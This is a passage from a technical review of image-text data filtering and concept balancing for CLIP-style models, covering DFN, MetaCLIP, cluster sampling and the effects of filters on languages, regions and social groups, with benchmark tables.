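| large | DFN without step 3 | 62.4% | 0.517 | 0.550 |
| large | DFN | 67.8% | 0.534 | 0.560 |
| xlarge | DataComp-1B recipe | 79.2% | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| xlarge | DFN | 81.4% | 0.649 | 0.669 |

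At the large scale, the whole ImageNet gain over DataComp-1B comes from the fine-tuning in step 3. The benchmark includes the test sets of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, so this step adapts the filter to some of the tasks used to evaluate it. In another comparison, with a ViT-B/16 model, the fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9 to 76.2 percent but lowered the 38-task average from 0.612 to 0.609. The ImageNet result therefore overstates the general improvement in the data.

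However, the fine-tuned filter also improves results beyond ImageNet. When Fang and colleagues added ImageNet's training images to a model's training data, the model did better on ImageNet but not on sketches, artworks or objects in unusual positions. Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet instead improved the results on all of these.

The checked captions were also more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. A ViT-L/14 model reached 77.4 percent on ImageNet when trained on these captions and pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP, compared with 81.4 percent when trained on DFN-2B alone. Adding the checked captions to DFN-2B brought no gain.

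The 357 million pairs are private, but Fang and colleagues also trained a filter from scratch on about 30 million pairs from public datasets. At the medium scale, a model trained on the data this filter selected scored 30.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 28.5 percent when the filter was OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which was trained on 400 million pairs. With the full DFN, the score was 37.1 percent.

### Later filters on DataComp

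Several later methods improve on DFN by combining it with other scores. In a comparison by Shechter and Carmon, DFN averages 0.364 on the medium pool. Adding NegCLIPLoss, which scores a pair by CLIP's training loss instead of by similarity alone, raises the average to 0.378 but adds only 0.4 points on ImageNet. Their own best dataset reaches 40.1 percent on ImageNet. Their reproduction of DFN with public resources reached only 34.2 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for the original, so the private data may matter, although the reproduction may also differ in other ways.

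Some filters help with some tasks more than others. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a filter built from a generative vision-language model. In tests on the medium pool, it improved retrieval more than classification. The researchers suspect that it favours fluent, readable captions, which matter more for matching whole sentences than for recognising objects.

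The plain CLIP score remains hard to beat without training a new filter. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) proposes keeping captions that carry more information, as measured from CLIP embeddings. At the small scale, this gave 3.0 to 3.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 2.5 percent without filtering and 5.1 percent with CLIP-score filtering. The gain over no filtering is therefore 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, although the paper describes it as 5 to 8.

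### A CLIP model that selects its own data

All these filters use a model that someone has already trained. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) instead let a CLIP model select pairs while it trains:

1. Train a new model on the whole pool for about one pass.
2. Score every pair in the pool with this model and select the top 30 percent.
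3. Add a second copy of the selected pairs to the whole pool, and draw the next round of training samples from this mixture.
4. Continue training the same model, and repeat steps 2 and 3 after each round.

The selected pairs make up 0.6/1.3, or 46 percent, of the mixture. Every pair stays in the pool, so if an early model gives a low score to an accurate caption about an unusual subject, a later version can still learn from the pair and select it.

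The main test used the 11.5 million pairs still available from DataComp's small pool. Every model in the table trained on 102 million samples, eight times the standard number for that scale, and the researchers repeated each run three times.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 9.0% | 19.0 |
| Only the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 17.3 |
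| Whole pool plus that top 30% | 9.8% | 19.6 |
| Self-filtering | 9.6% | 19.2 |
| New model trained on the final self-filtered mixture | 9.9% | 19.7 |

The ImageNet gain over the whole pool is larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.1 points. The averages varied by about 1 point between runs, so only the poor result with the top 30 percent alone stands out. Training a new model on the final mixture gave the best scores, but it also requires the computation used to make the mixture.

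Training a new model from scratch for every round wastes computation. In a separate test, the researchers trained four models in turn, each on data chosen by the one before, and the average rose from 13.5 to 15.6. A single model averaged 18.4 when trained on the whole pool for as long as the four combined. Self-filtering therefore keeps the same model throughout.

On the medium pool, the model passed over the data once, filtering each new tenth before training on it, and again did better than a model trained without filtering. The medium pool has 128 million pairs, a hundredth of CommonPool, so the experiments show that self-filtering can work but not that it can replace DFN for billions of pairs. They also don't count the compute used for scoring.

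The method depends on better models selecting better data. This seems to conflict with what Fang and colleagues found, but they compared separate models with different training data, while Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared successive versions of one model.

### Stricter thresholds and individual phrases

The best threshold depends on how clean the data already are. In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) tested several thresholds on 2.2 million pairs from CC3M, whose captions had already been extensively cleaned. They trained each ViT-B/32 model for the same number of steps. One of their tests, SugarCrepe, checks whether a model can tell an accurate caption from one with a small mistake.

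| Share kept by CLIP score | ImageNet | SugarCrepe | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.41% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| 90% | 7.49% | 57.9% | 44.9% |
| 80% | 7.46% | 57.8% | 46.9% |
| 70% | 7.56% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| 60% | 7.59% | 58.1% | 43.7% |
| 50% | 7.48% | 57.9% | 42.5% |

Most measures peak when the filter keeps 60 to 80 percent of the data, whereas keeping about 30 percent worked best for medium CommonPool, which is much noisier. But each row is a single run, and the ImageNet results span less than 0.2 points, so the exact peak is unreliable.

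Go and colleagues think that stricter thresholds stop helping because one score for the whole caption can't show which parts of it match. They replace the main noun in each phrase with a made-up word and measure how far the CLIP score falls. For an image $I$ and caption $T$ with $K$ phrases, the pair's score is

$$\mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(s(I,T)-s(I,\tilde T_j)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the CLIP score and $\tilde T_j$ is the caption with the noun in phrase $j$ replaced by a made-up word. Each made-up word has the same number of tokens, capitalisation and plural ending as the noun it replaces, so that these features don't affect the result.

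Suppose two invented captions both score 0.30. In "a dog on a sofa", replacing "dog" lowers the score to 0.22 and replacing "sofa" lowers it to 0.26, so $\mu$ is 0.06. In "sofa with free delivery", replacing "sofa" lowers the score to 0.22 but replacing "delivery" doesn't change it, so $\mu$ is 0.04. The method ranks the dog caption higher, while an ordinary CLIP-score filter ranks the two equally.

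The full procedure keeps the top 70 percent by CLIP score and then removes the pairs with the lowest $\mu$ until half the original data remain. The table gives averages over two runs. The VL-CheckList column measures whether models recognise relations between objects.

| Training data | ImageNet | SugarCrepe | VL-CheckList relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 7.27% | 57.8% | 37.7% |
| Random half | 7.06% | 57.6% | 39.2% |
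| Top half by CLIP score | 7.30% | 58.0% | 38.6% |
| Half selected by phrases | 7.43% | 58.5% | 39.6% |

Go and colleagues emphasise that phrase-level selection scores 1.9 points higher on relations than training on all the pairs. Training on a random half of the data gives three quarters of that gain, and the remaining 0.5 points are no larger than the difference between the two random-half runs. The evidence for phrase-level selection is therefore weak even on this small dataset. The whole dataset has about 1/5,800 as many pairs as CommonPool, far too few to show how the method would work on web-sized data.

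### Rewriting the caption

Instead of discarding a good photograph with a bad caption, a developer can have a vision-language model write a new one. The carmaker XPeng did this for an image encoder described in *TuringViT* (2026). Its team took images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, removed those that were blurred, tiny or oddly shaped, and had several models write captions for the rest. After checking the captions against the images, the team scored them with

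$$S(I,c)=-\ell(I,c;P)+\alpha\,q(c)$$

and kept the highest-scoring caption for each image. Here $\ell$ is a contrastive loss for image $I$ and caption $c$, computed against a pool $P$ of other images and captions. The term $q(c)$ measures how much information the caption contains, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The score depends on the other images in the pool. Suppose a photograph shows a corgi in a raincoat and the pool contains two other dog photographs. The caption "a dog" might have a similarity of 0.27 with the corgi photograph and 0.26 with each of the others. With $t=100$, the probability that it belongs to the corgi photograph is only $e^{27}/(e^{27}+2e^{26})=0.58$. If "a corgi in a yellow raincoat" has a similarity of 0.30 with its own image and 0.15 with the others, its probability is almost 1. Both captions would pass a similarity threshold of 0.26, but the specific one gets a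 much higher relative score.

XPeng's final dataset has 850 million pairs, large enough to be relevant to web-scale training. The larger of its two encoders averaged 83.6 percent over ImageNet and five related tests, compared with 83.4 for a SigLIP 2 model that Google trained on 10 billion images. The gap doesn't isolate the benefit of the scoring, because the models also differ in design, image resolution and training. XPeng's encoder first learned to imitate an existing CLIP model, so comparing the dataset sizes leaves out the data used to train that model.

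XPeng tested caption rewriting more directly, on 25 million images. With the same model and ten epochs of training, replacing the web captions with rewritten ones raised the average over the six tests from 49.4 to 60.7 percent. Accuracy rose from 56.6 to 64.8 percent on ImageNet and from 36.6 to 53.7 percent on ObjectNet. Because the method both writes new captions and chooses among them, the result doesn't show how much relative scoring contributed. Like a filter trained on better data, the captioning models also bring in knowledge from their own training.

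In the same series of tests, after two other changes to training, filtering reduced the data from 25 to 20 million pairs and raised the average from 74.4 to 76.8 percent. Filtering therefore still helped when captions had been rewritten. The tests didn't include a random subset of 20 million pairs for comparison, but the gain is more convincing because the number of epochs was fixed, so the filtered run had a fifth less training.

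Rewriting noisy captions doesn't always work better than discarding them. Maini and colleagues compared T-MARS with an earlier method that replaced noisy captions in DataComp's medium pool with BLIP's. The two did about equally well on average, but T-MARS was more than 2 points better on ImageNet. A captioning model can also lose information that the picture alone doesn't reveal, for example by replacing "Porsche Cayman S" with "a silver sports car".

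Better captions may also reduce the advantage of a better filter. *MobileCLIP2* (2025), a paper on a family of compact CLIP models, compared 12 million pairs from DataComp-1B with 12 million from DFN-5B, a larger dataset selected by DFN. The DFN pairs gave up to 6 percent better results with ordinary training. The gain was smaller when the models also learned from generated captions and the outputs of stronger models.

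## Balancing the concepts in the data

A filter that scores image-text pairs one at a time doesn't account for how many similar pairs the dataset already has. Even if every caption were accurate, some subjects would appear far more often than others. Balancing makes a pair's chance of selection depend on how common its concepts are.

### How MetaCLIP selects pairs

OpenAI balanced CLIP's training data but published few details. Radford and colleagues wrote only that they looked for texts containing one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, reconstructed the procedure at Meta and called their version MetaCLIP. It starts from a list of 500,000 entries:

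| Source | Entries | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Words in English Wikipedia | 251,465 | Occur at least 100 times |
| Two-word phrases in Wikipedia | 100,646 | Words occur together far more often than chance predicts |
| WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning | 86,654 | None |
| Titles of Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | Enough page views |

A program searches every English caption for these entries and drops captions that contain none, such as bare dates. About half the captions remain. From 15 Common Crawl snapshots, this left 1.6 billion image-text pairs with 5.6 billion matches, an average of 3.5 per caption.

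The matches have a long-tailed distribution, in which a few concepts are very common and a great many are rare. "Of" has 120 million matches and "photo" has 54 million, while "Kunta Kinte" has 201 and 114,000 entries have none. Only 16,000 entries, 3.2 percent of the list, have more than 20,000 matches each, but they account for about 95 percent of all matches. (The paper reports 94.5 percent, though its rounded counts imply 95.5.)

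MetaCLIP then thins out the common concepts:

1. Count the matches $n_e$ for each entry $e$.
2. Give each entry the probability $p_e=\min(1,\,t/n_e)$. The threshold $t$ is 20,000.
3. For each pair, draw every matched entry with its own probability.
4. Keep the pair if the program draws at least one of its entries.

A pair's chance of selection is therefore

$$P=1-\prod_{e}(1-p_e)$$

where the product runs over the entries in its caption. For "photo", $p_e$ is 20,000 / 54,000,000, or 1 in 2,700, so a caption that matches nothing else almost never survives. The invented caption "photo of a street in Tokyo" has a 4.9 percent chance, nearly all of it from "street" (about 1 million matches) and "Tokyo" (713,000). "Photo of Kunta Kinte" is certain to survive because the name has fewer than 20,000 matches.

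The program keeps about 20,000 pairs through the entry "photo" and keeps other captions containing the word through rarer entries. The rule therefore doesn't cap the total at 20,000, the number that Xu and colleagues say remain. Removing words like "photo" from the list made almost no difference to the trained models, because the program so rarely selects a pair through them.

Other developers have adapted the rule. Meta's Llama 3 recipe, covered below, uses the square root of $t/n_e$, which cuts common concepts less sharply. *MicroCLIP* (2026) applies the original formula to microscope images, with a threshold of 5,000 for each combination of cell structure and cell line. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) assigns concepts to each image by comparing embeddings, so it can balance images whose captions are noisy or missing.

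### What balancing adds to accuracy

To measure the effect of each step, Xu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models on 12.8 billion samples each, with OpenAI's training settings.

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl | about 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| English captions only | 400 million | 57.4% |
| Captions that match an entry, unbalanced | 400 million | 60.8% |
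| Captions that match an entry, balanced | 400 million | 65.5% |
| All captions that match an entry, unbalanced | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 63.4% |

Balancing added 4.7 points at the same dataset size and training length, more than selecting English captions or matching them to the list did. Training on all 1.6 billion matched pairs added only 1.1 points over the unbalanced 400 million, so 400 million balanced pairs worked better than the whole pool. These differences are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.1 points.

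The benefit was smaller across 26 tasks, where average accuracy rose from 56.6 percent with the whole unbalanced pool to 58.2 percent with the balanced set. Accuracy improved on 19 tasks and fell on seven. Recognition of bird species rose from 50.8 to 63.4 percent and of aircraft models from 19.9 to 26.8 percent. But accuracy fell from 58.2 to 41.5 percent on MNIST's handwritten digits, from 41.4 to 35.8 percent on traffic signs, and from 77.0 to 70.7 percent on Stanford Cars, a test of recognizing car models.

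MNIST scores are erratic, but this drop has a plausible cause. The entries "1", "2" and "3" have 30 to 47 million matches each, so the rule discards nearly every caption that matches a digit but no rarer entry. On Cars, accuracy fell as the threshold became stricter, from 77.0 percent without balancing to 72.0 with $t$ at 35,000, 70.7 at 20,000 and 69.4 at 15,000. Cars may be so common on the web that balancing removes many useful examples. None of the 196 car models in the test is on the list of entries, so giving a car's full model name in a caption doesn't help the pair survive balancing. The missing names can't be the whole explanation, though, because only one of the 200 bird species is on the list, yet accuracy on birds rose by 12.6 points.

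ImageNet accuracy barely changed with the threshold, staying between 65.4 and 65.5 percent for all three values. Resampling the common pairs during training, instead of fixing the subset in advance, raised accuracy to 66.1 percent. Resampling adds variety among common concepts without making them more frequent in training.

### Larger sets and looser thresholds

Xu and colleagues also collected a larger pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs. The old threshold of 20,000 selected 1 billion of these, and a looser threshold of 170,000 selected 2.5 billion. The table compares ViT-L/14 models, all trained on 12.8 billion samples.

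| Test | 400M pairs, t = 20,000 | 1B pairs, t = 20,000 | 2.5B pairs, t = 170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Birds | 75.9% | 83.1% | 80.1% |
| Aircraft | 40.4% | 48.9% | 44.6% |
| Flowers | 76.4% | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| Cars | 84.7% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| MNIST | 61.7% | 53.8% | 64.4% |
| Average over 26 tasks | 67.1% | 70.2% | 69.8% |

Compared with the 400-million set, the 1-billion set mostly adds pairs with rare concepts, because the threshold still limits the common ones. It gives better results on birds, aircraft and flowers than the 2.5-billion set, which has a looser threshold but does better on cars and digits. The two smaller models that Xu and colleagues trained show the same pattern on all five tests. The two sets are about equal on ImageNet and on average, so the choice between them depends on what the model is for.

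Balancing doesn't seem to replace filtering by CLIP score. When Xu and colleagues applied their method to CommonPool, a ViT-L/14 model trained on the resulting billion pairs scored 76.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 79.2 percent for one trained on DataComp-1B, which comes from the same pool. The comparison isn't exact, because the batch sizes differ and DataComp's filter favours images that resemble ImageNet's. Xu and colleagues blame CommonPool itself, because they suspect that its makers missed many good websites by collecting only image addresses that begin with "http".

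### Concept balance or richer captions

Besides changing the mix of concepts, MetaCLIP's rule favours captions that match many entries, because each matched entry gives a caption another chance of selection. If each entry has a selection probability of 2 percent, a caption that matches five entries has a 9.6 percent chance of being selected. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since such captions tend to contain more information.

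People also rated 100 random pairs from the balanced data and 100 from the unbalanced data on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for how well the text fits the image was 4.41 with balancing and 3.72 without. For the quality of the text alone, it was 4.67 with balancing and 4.06 without. The balancing rule therefore works partly as a quality filter, so the gain of 4.7 points on ImageNet can't all come from a more even mix of concepts. The experiment didn't include a control set with equally rich captions but the original mix of concepts, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

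Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, come closer to separating them. They used existing models to label the objects and other concepts in 128 million images from CommonPool. During training, a program draws 20,480 pairs at random and selects 4,096 of them as a batch, always adding the pair with the highest score next. For an image $i$ with a set of concepts $C_i$, the score is

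$$h(i)=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c\in C_i}\left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\frac{1}{F_c}\right)$$

Here $t_c$ is the target number of images with concept $c$, $n_c$ is the number already in the batch, and $F_c$ is the number among the 20,480 candidates. A concept that has reached its target contributes zero.

Suppose the target is 10 images per concept, and the batch already has eight dogs but no lutes. If the candidates include 500 dogs and two lutes, an image of a dog alone scores 0.2 + 0.002, or about 0.20. An image of a dog beside a lute scores the average of 0.202 and 1.5, or about 0.85, so the program selects it first. Because the score is an average, having many concepts does not by itself raise an image's score.

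Ghosh and colleagues compared these batches with random ones and with a fixed subset of 25.6 million pairs, which they selected by applying MetaCLIP's approach to the detected concepts. They trained every model on 128 million samples.

| Selection | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, 25 tasks | SigLIP, ImageNet | SigLIP, 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.3% | 28.2% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Fixed MetaCLIP-style subset | 18.2% | 26.9% | 20.3% | 28.0% |
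| Balanced batches | 21.9% | 30.7% | 24.1% | 30.9% |

The fixed subset raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but lowered its average accuracy. Repetition probably explains part of the drop, since the model went through the subset five times but through the whole pool only once. In DataComp's experiments, training on a random quarter of a pool this size lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 2 points, so the comparison understates the benefit of a better mix. Balanced batches also repeat images, but they draw on the whole pool.

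These batches probably also contain fewer images without a recognisable object. That is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because removing all such images from DataComp's medium pool raised ImageNet accuracy by only half a point. The results are therefore good evidence that a more even mix itself helps.

Training on images that contain many concepts also helps, at least with retrieval. In a separate experiment, Ghosh and colleagues filled each batch with the images that had the most concepts, without balancing the concepts, and CLIP's average retrieval score rose from 12.9 to 16.4 percent. Retrieval tests use scenes with many objects, while most ImageNet pictures show only one.

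The benefits of balancing and CLIP-score filtering overlap somewhat. When Ghosh and colleagues first kept the top 30 percent of pairs by CLIP score, balanced batches raised ImageNet accuracy from 27.3 to 30.1 percent, a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 without the filter. The gain also shrank in a run ten times as long, in which some images could appear up to 50 times. These figures don't account for the work of labelling the images, although developers can reuse the labels for later models.

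### When balancing repeats rare images

Balancing worked much less well in DataComp. DataComp ran an object detector on its medium pool and sorted the images into 1,203 object classes, plus a group for images with no detected object. It then built a training set of 128 million samples with an equal number, about 106,000, from each group. ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6 to 3.8 percent, and the 38-task average fell from 0.258 to 0.141. Balancing its best filtered set the same way lowered ImageNet accuracy from 29.7 to 3.4 percent.

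The contrastive loss diverged in these runs, meaning that training became unstable. The developers suspect that repeating rare images caused this. If a class has only ten images, each must appear about 10,600 times in the training set. A batch of 4,096 that contains one of these images then contains another copy of it about a third of the time, and the loss treats the copy's caption as wrong.

They didn't test this explanation, and it may be incomplete. Balancing by the position of objects on a 5 × 5 grid also failed, scoring 4.0 percent on ImageNet. With so few groups, extreme repetition would occur only if hardly any images had an object in some part of the grid. Still, MetaCLIP clearly differs in that its rule thins out common concepts but never adds copies of rare pairs.

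More recent work shows that repeating rare images can help if the repetition is moderate. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sort images into about 50,000 clusters by their embeddings. The number of samples they draw from cluster $i$ in each epoch is

$$S_i=T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

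where $c_i$ is the size of the cluster and $T$ is the total number of samples. With $\alpha=1$, the draw keeps the original proportions, and with $\alpha=0$ every cluster gets an equal share. At $\alpha=0.2$, a cluster of a million images gets only four times as many samples as a cluster of a thousand. If a small cluster has fewer images than its share, the program repeats some of them.

The next table gives results for DataComp images that had already passed DFN, the trained filter described above. *Let It Wag!* is a test of 290 concepts that are rare in web data.

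| α | ImageNet accuracy | *Let It Wag!* accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal shares) | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.4 | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 1 (original proportions) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 (common concepts favoured) | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Even equal shares worked well here, and one likely reason is the large number of groups. Dividing 65 million samples, half of this dataset, equally among 50,000 clusters takes only about 1,300 from each, compared with DataComp's 106,000 per class, so rare images need far fewer repeats. Liang and colleagues merge very similar clusters, which raises the number per cluster somewhat. A slight imbalance gave the best results, but it beat equal shares by only 0.7 points, and each setting appears to have been run only once.

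In a longer test, Liang and colleagues drew a new half of the data for every epoch. With random draws, the model reached 66.2 percent on ImageNet and 36.2 percent on *Let It Wag!*. Drawing by cluster with $\alpha=0.2$ raised these scores to 69.2 and 46.5 percent, so the gain on the rare concepts in *Let It Wag!* was more than three times the gain on ImageNet.

Compared with training on a fixed random half of the data, balancing clusters of images raised accuracy on birds from 50.7 to 65.2 percent, but lowered it on Cars from 83.7 to 74.7 percent and on MNIST from 53.3 to 41.2 percent. MetaCLIP, which balances words in captions instead, also improved accuracy on birds and reduced it on Cars and MNIST, so the losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

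### Pruning by the complexity of clusters

Equal numbers are not the only possible target. A cluster of nearly identical product photos may need fewer examples than a cluster of varied street scenes. In the 2024 follow-up to SemDeDup, Abbas and colleagues therefore decide how many images to keep from how varied each cluster is. They first remove duplicates, because large groups of copies would otherwise dominate the clusters, and then drop pairs with low CLIP scores. For each remaining cluster $j$ they calculate

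$$C_j=d_{\text{inter},j}\cdot d_{\text{intra},j}$$

The first factor is the average distance from the cluster's centre to the 20 nearest other centres, and the second is the average distance from the cluster's images to its own centre. The cluster's share of the final dataset is

$$P_j=\frac{e^{C_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{C_i/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.1. Suppose the street scenes have distances of 0.6 and 0.5, so $C_j$ is 0.30, while the product photos have 0.3 and 0.3, so $C_j$ is 0.09. The street scenes then get $e^{2.1}$, or about eight times, as many places. If a cluster has too few images to fill its share, an optimisation step finds the closest possible division. Within each cluster, the method keeps the images farthest from the centre, which are the least typical.

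A ViT-B/32 model trained this way on LAION data reached 64.1 percent on ImageNet, compared with 63.0 percent for a published model trained on LAION-400M, and used only 27.7 percent as much data and computation. (Another passage in the paper gives 65.4 percent for what seems to be the same run.) But the method started from the unusually clean LAION-440M, so the comparison also includes the effects of that set's earlier filtering and of deduplication.

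On DataComp's medium pool, where the number of samples seen is fixed, the version that did best on ImageNet scored 33.4 percent on it, about the same as T-MARS and 6 points above the plain CLIP-score filter. It scored 26.8 on retrieval, compared with 25.1 for the CLIP-score filter. These results again combine deduplication, filtering and pruning, so they don't show what the complexity measure adds.

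Liang and colleagues object that this kind of pruning can remove a larger share of the images in rare clusters than in common ones. The formula ignores cluster size, so it keeps few images of a subject whose pictures look alike, even if that subject is already rare in the dataset.

### Why CLIP tolerates uneven data

CLIP learns rare concepts better than one might expect from such uneven data. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares it with ordinary classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Both kinds of model tend to be more accurate on classes with more training images, but the link is weaker in CLIP and weakens further with larger datasets.

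One reason is that CLIP compares each image only with the captions in its batch. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, so the common ones always compete with the rare ones. A batch of 1,024 captioned ImageNet pictures contains only about 600 of the classes, and a batch of web data contains a much smaller share of the concepts in the dataset. So when the correct concept is rare, many of the common ones are missing from the batch, and the model is less likely to learn to favour them.

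To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that chose among a random subset of classes at each step. These classifiers favoured common classes much less, about as little as a CLIP model trained on simple captions made from class names. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best. More descriptive captions also made CLIP more accurate and less dependent on how common a class was. This is another reason to expect that part of MetaCLIP's gain comes from richer captions.

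This tolerance may explain why Liang and colleagues did slightly better without making the clusters equal. But a model can be less sensitive to imbalance than a classifier and still improve when the data are more even. Wen and colleagues' controlled experiments also used small datasets, of 0.45 to 15 million pairs.

The tolerance has limits. When Wen and colleagues cut the rare classes to one image each, or to none, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on them. It did much better with a text encoder taken from an existing CLIP model, which had already learned about those classes from other data. Resampling can't supply such knowledge, so only new data would help with the 114,000 entries on MetaCLIP's list that had no matches.

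## Effects on languages, regions and social groups

Many of the results so far were measured on ImageNet and COCO, which consist mostly of photographs from a few Western countries. A filter can raise scores on both while making a model worse at recognising things elsewhere. Other datasets can reveal this. Dollar Street has photographs of household items from 63 countries, with each household's monthly income. GeoDE covers 40 kinds of object from six world regions, and a test drawn from the Google Landmarks Dataset has 884 landmarks in 84 countries.

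### How filters exclude languages and places

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected web images with captions in every language for *MetaCLIP 2*, and only about 44 percent of the captions were in English. An English-only rule discards the other captions and their images, many of which show places where people write in other languages.

A CLIP-score threshold can remove non-English captions even without a language rule. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so the model handles many other languages poorly. Suppose a photograph of a charcoal stove scores 0.27 with the caption "charcoal stove" and 0.17 with the Swahili "jiko la mkaa". Both captions are accurate, but DataComp's threshold of 0.243 would keep only the English one. Even the pair with the English caption may be removed if CLIP saw few such stoves in training and doesn't recognise this one.

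*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) found that training on captions machine-translated into English worked better than training on the original captions, but the gain depended on filtering the whole pool again after translation. This suggests that the filter had been rejecting useful pairs because of the language of their captions.

The audit *Who's in and who's out?* examined which pairs in CommonPool fail the CLIP-score threshold. The researchers automatically inferred which groups and places the images, captions and websites relate to. The filter removed pairs related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and it was more likely to keep pairs related to Western countries. Some of the groups whose pairs it removed most often were already scarce in the pool. Pairs from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites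 passed far more often than average. The researchers trained no models on the data, so they did not measure how much worse a model becomes for the people and places whose pairs the filter removes.

### Training with and without the English rule

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on trained models by comparing three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images: only the pairs with English captions, the pairs in all languages, and all pairs with their captions machine-translated into English. They trained three SigLIP models with ViT-B/16 encoders on each version, using 10 billion samples per model. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

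| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, text found for image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Naming the country of a GeoDE photograph | 16.4 | 26.3 | 26.2 |

English-only filtering improved results on both standard tests but made the model worse at recognizing landmarks. One English-only model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Canada. On Dollar Street and GeoDE, only the translated data gave a clear improvement, while gains from the untranslated data were no larger than the variation between runs. The test prompts are in English, which probably puts a model trained on many languages at a disadvantage.

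The English-only models recognised 29.9 percent of items from the poorest households on Dollar Street and 62.4 percent from the richest. With translated data, the gap shrank from 32.5 points to 27.4.

For the last row of the table, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings, using at most ten photographs per country. The result shows how much information the embeddings contain about where a picture comes from, which is only indirect evidence of how well a model recognises what is in the picture.

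Pouget and colleagues also looked for a compromise by training a model on translated data for five sixths of the run and then on English data. It matched the English-only models on ImageNet, at 70.3 percent, and reached 45.9 percent on landmarks, keeping only about a third of the gain from translated data. Mixing the two datasets throughout training, with five parts English to one part translated, did slightly better on landmarks (46.4 percent) at the same ImageNet accuracy. Starting with English and finishing on translated data lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 2 points.

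The conflict remained after quality filtering. The team removed about 60 percent of the pairs using a similarity model trained on data from all languages, so that it could judge non-English captions. After this filtering, the English-only model was 0.6 points better on ImageNet and 2.5 points worse on landmarks than the model trained on translated data. Each result comes from a single run.

### A CLIP-score filter at equal dataset size

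Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested the score threshold separately from the English rule. From a new Google collection of 100 billion pairs, they made three datasets of 5 billion. One was a sample of the English pairs, and another contained English pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model had scored highly. For the third, they used a classifier of their own, trained on the multilingual web data to recognise matching pairs. They trained a model with a ViT-L/16 encoder on each. These are the accuracies after 30 billion samples, converted from the paper's error rates:

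| Test | English sample | CLIP filter | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| COCO, text found for image | 63.0% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Dollar Street | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter raised the scores on both standard tests and lowered the other three. The first two datasets are both in English and the same size, so neither language nor dataset size explains the lower scores. This is stronger evidence against the threshold than the audit provides, though the paper reports no repeated runs.

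As training went on, the CLIP filter's lead on ImageNet shrank and its deficit in naming countries grew. After 1 billion samples, the lead was 3.5 points and the deficit 4.0. After 30 billion, the lead was 0.4 points and the deficit 10.3.

On Dollar Street, the CLIP filter lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for households in the lowest income group and by 3.4 for those in the highest, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 32.7 to 30.1 points. The filter also improved one measure of gender bias. Models trained on unfiltered web data usually match a random ImageNet picture with the label "Male" rather than "Female", and the filtered model's choices were closer to an even split at all five points where the team tested it.

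Training on data filtered with Google's classifier gave the best recognition of household objects but by far the worst recognition of landmarks and countries. A test of household objects alone can therefore show an improvement even when a model has lost much of its information about places.

### Adding data and rebalancing languages

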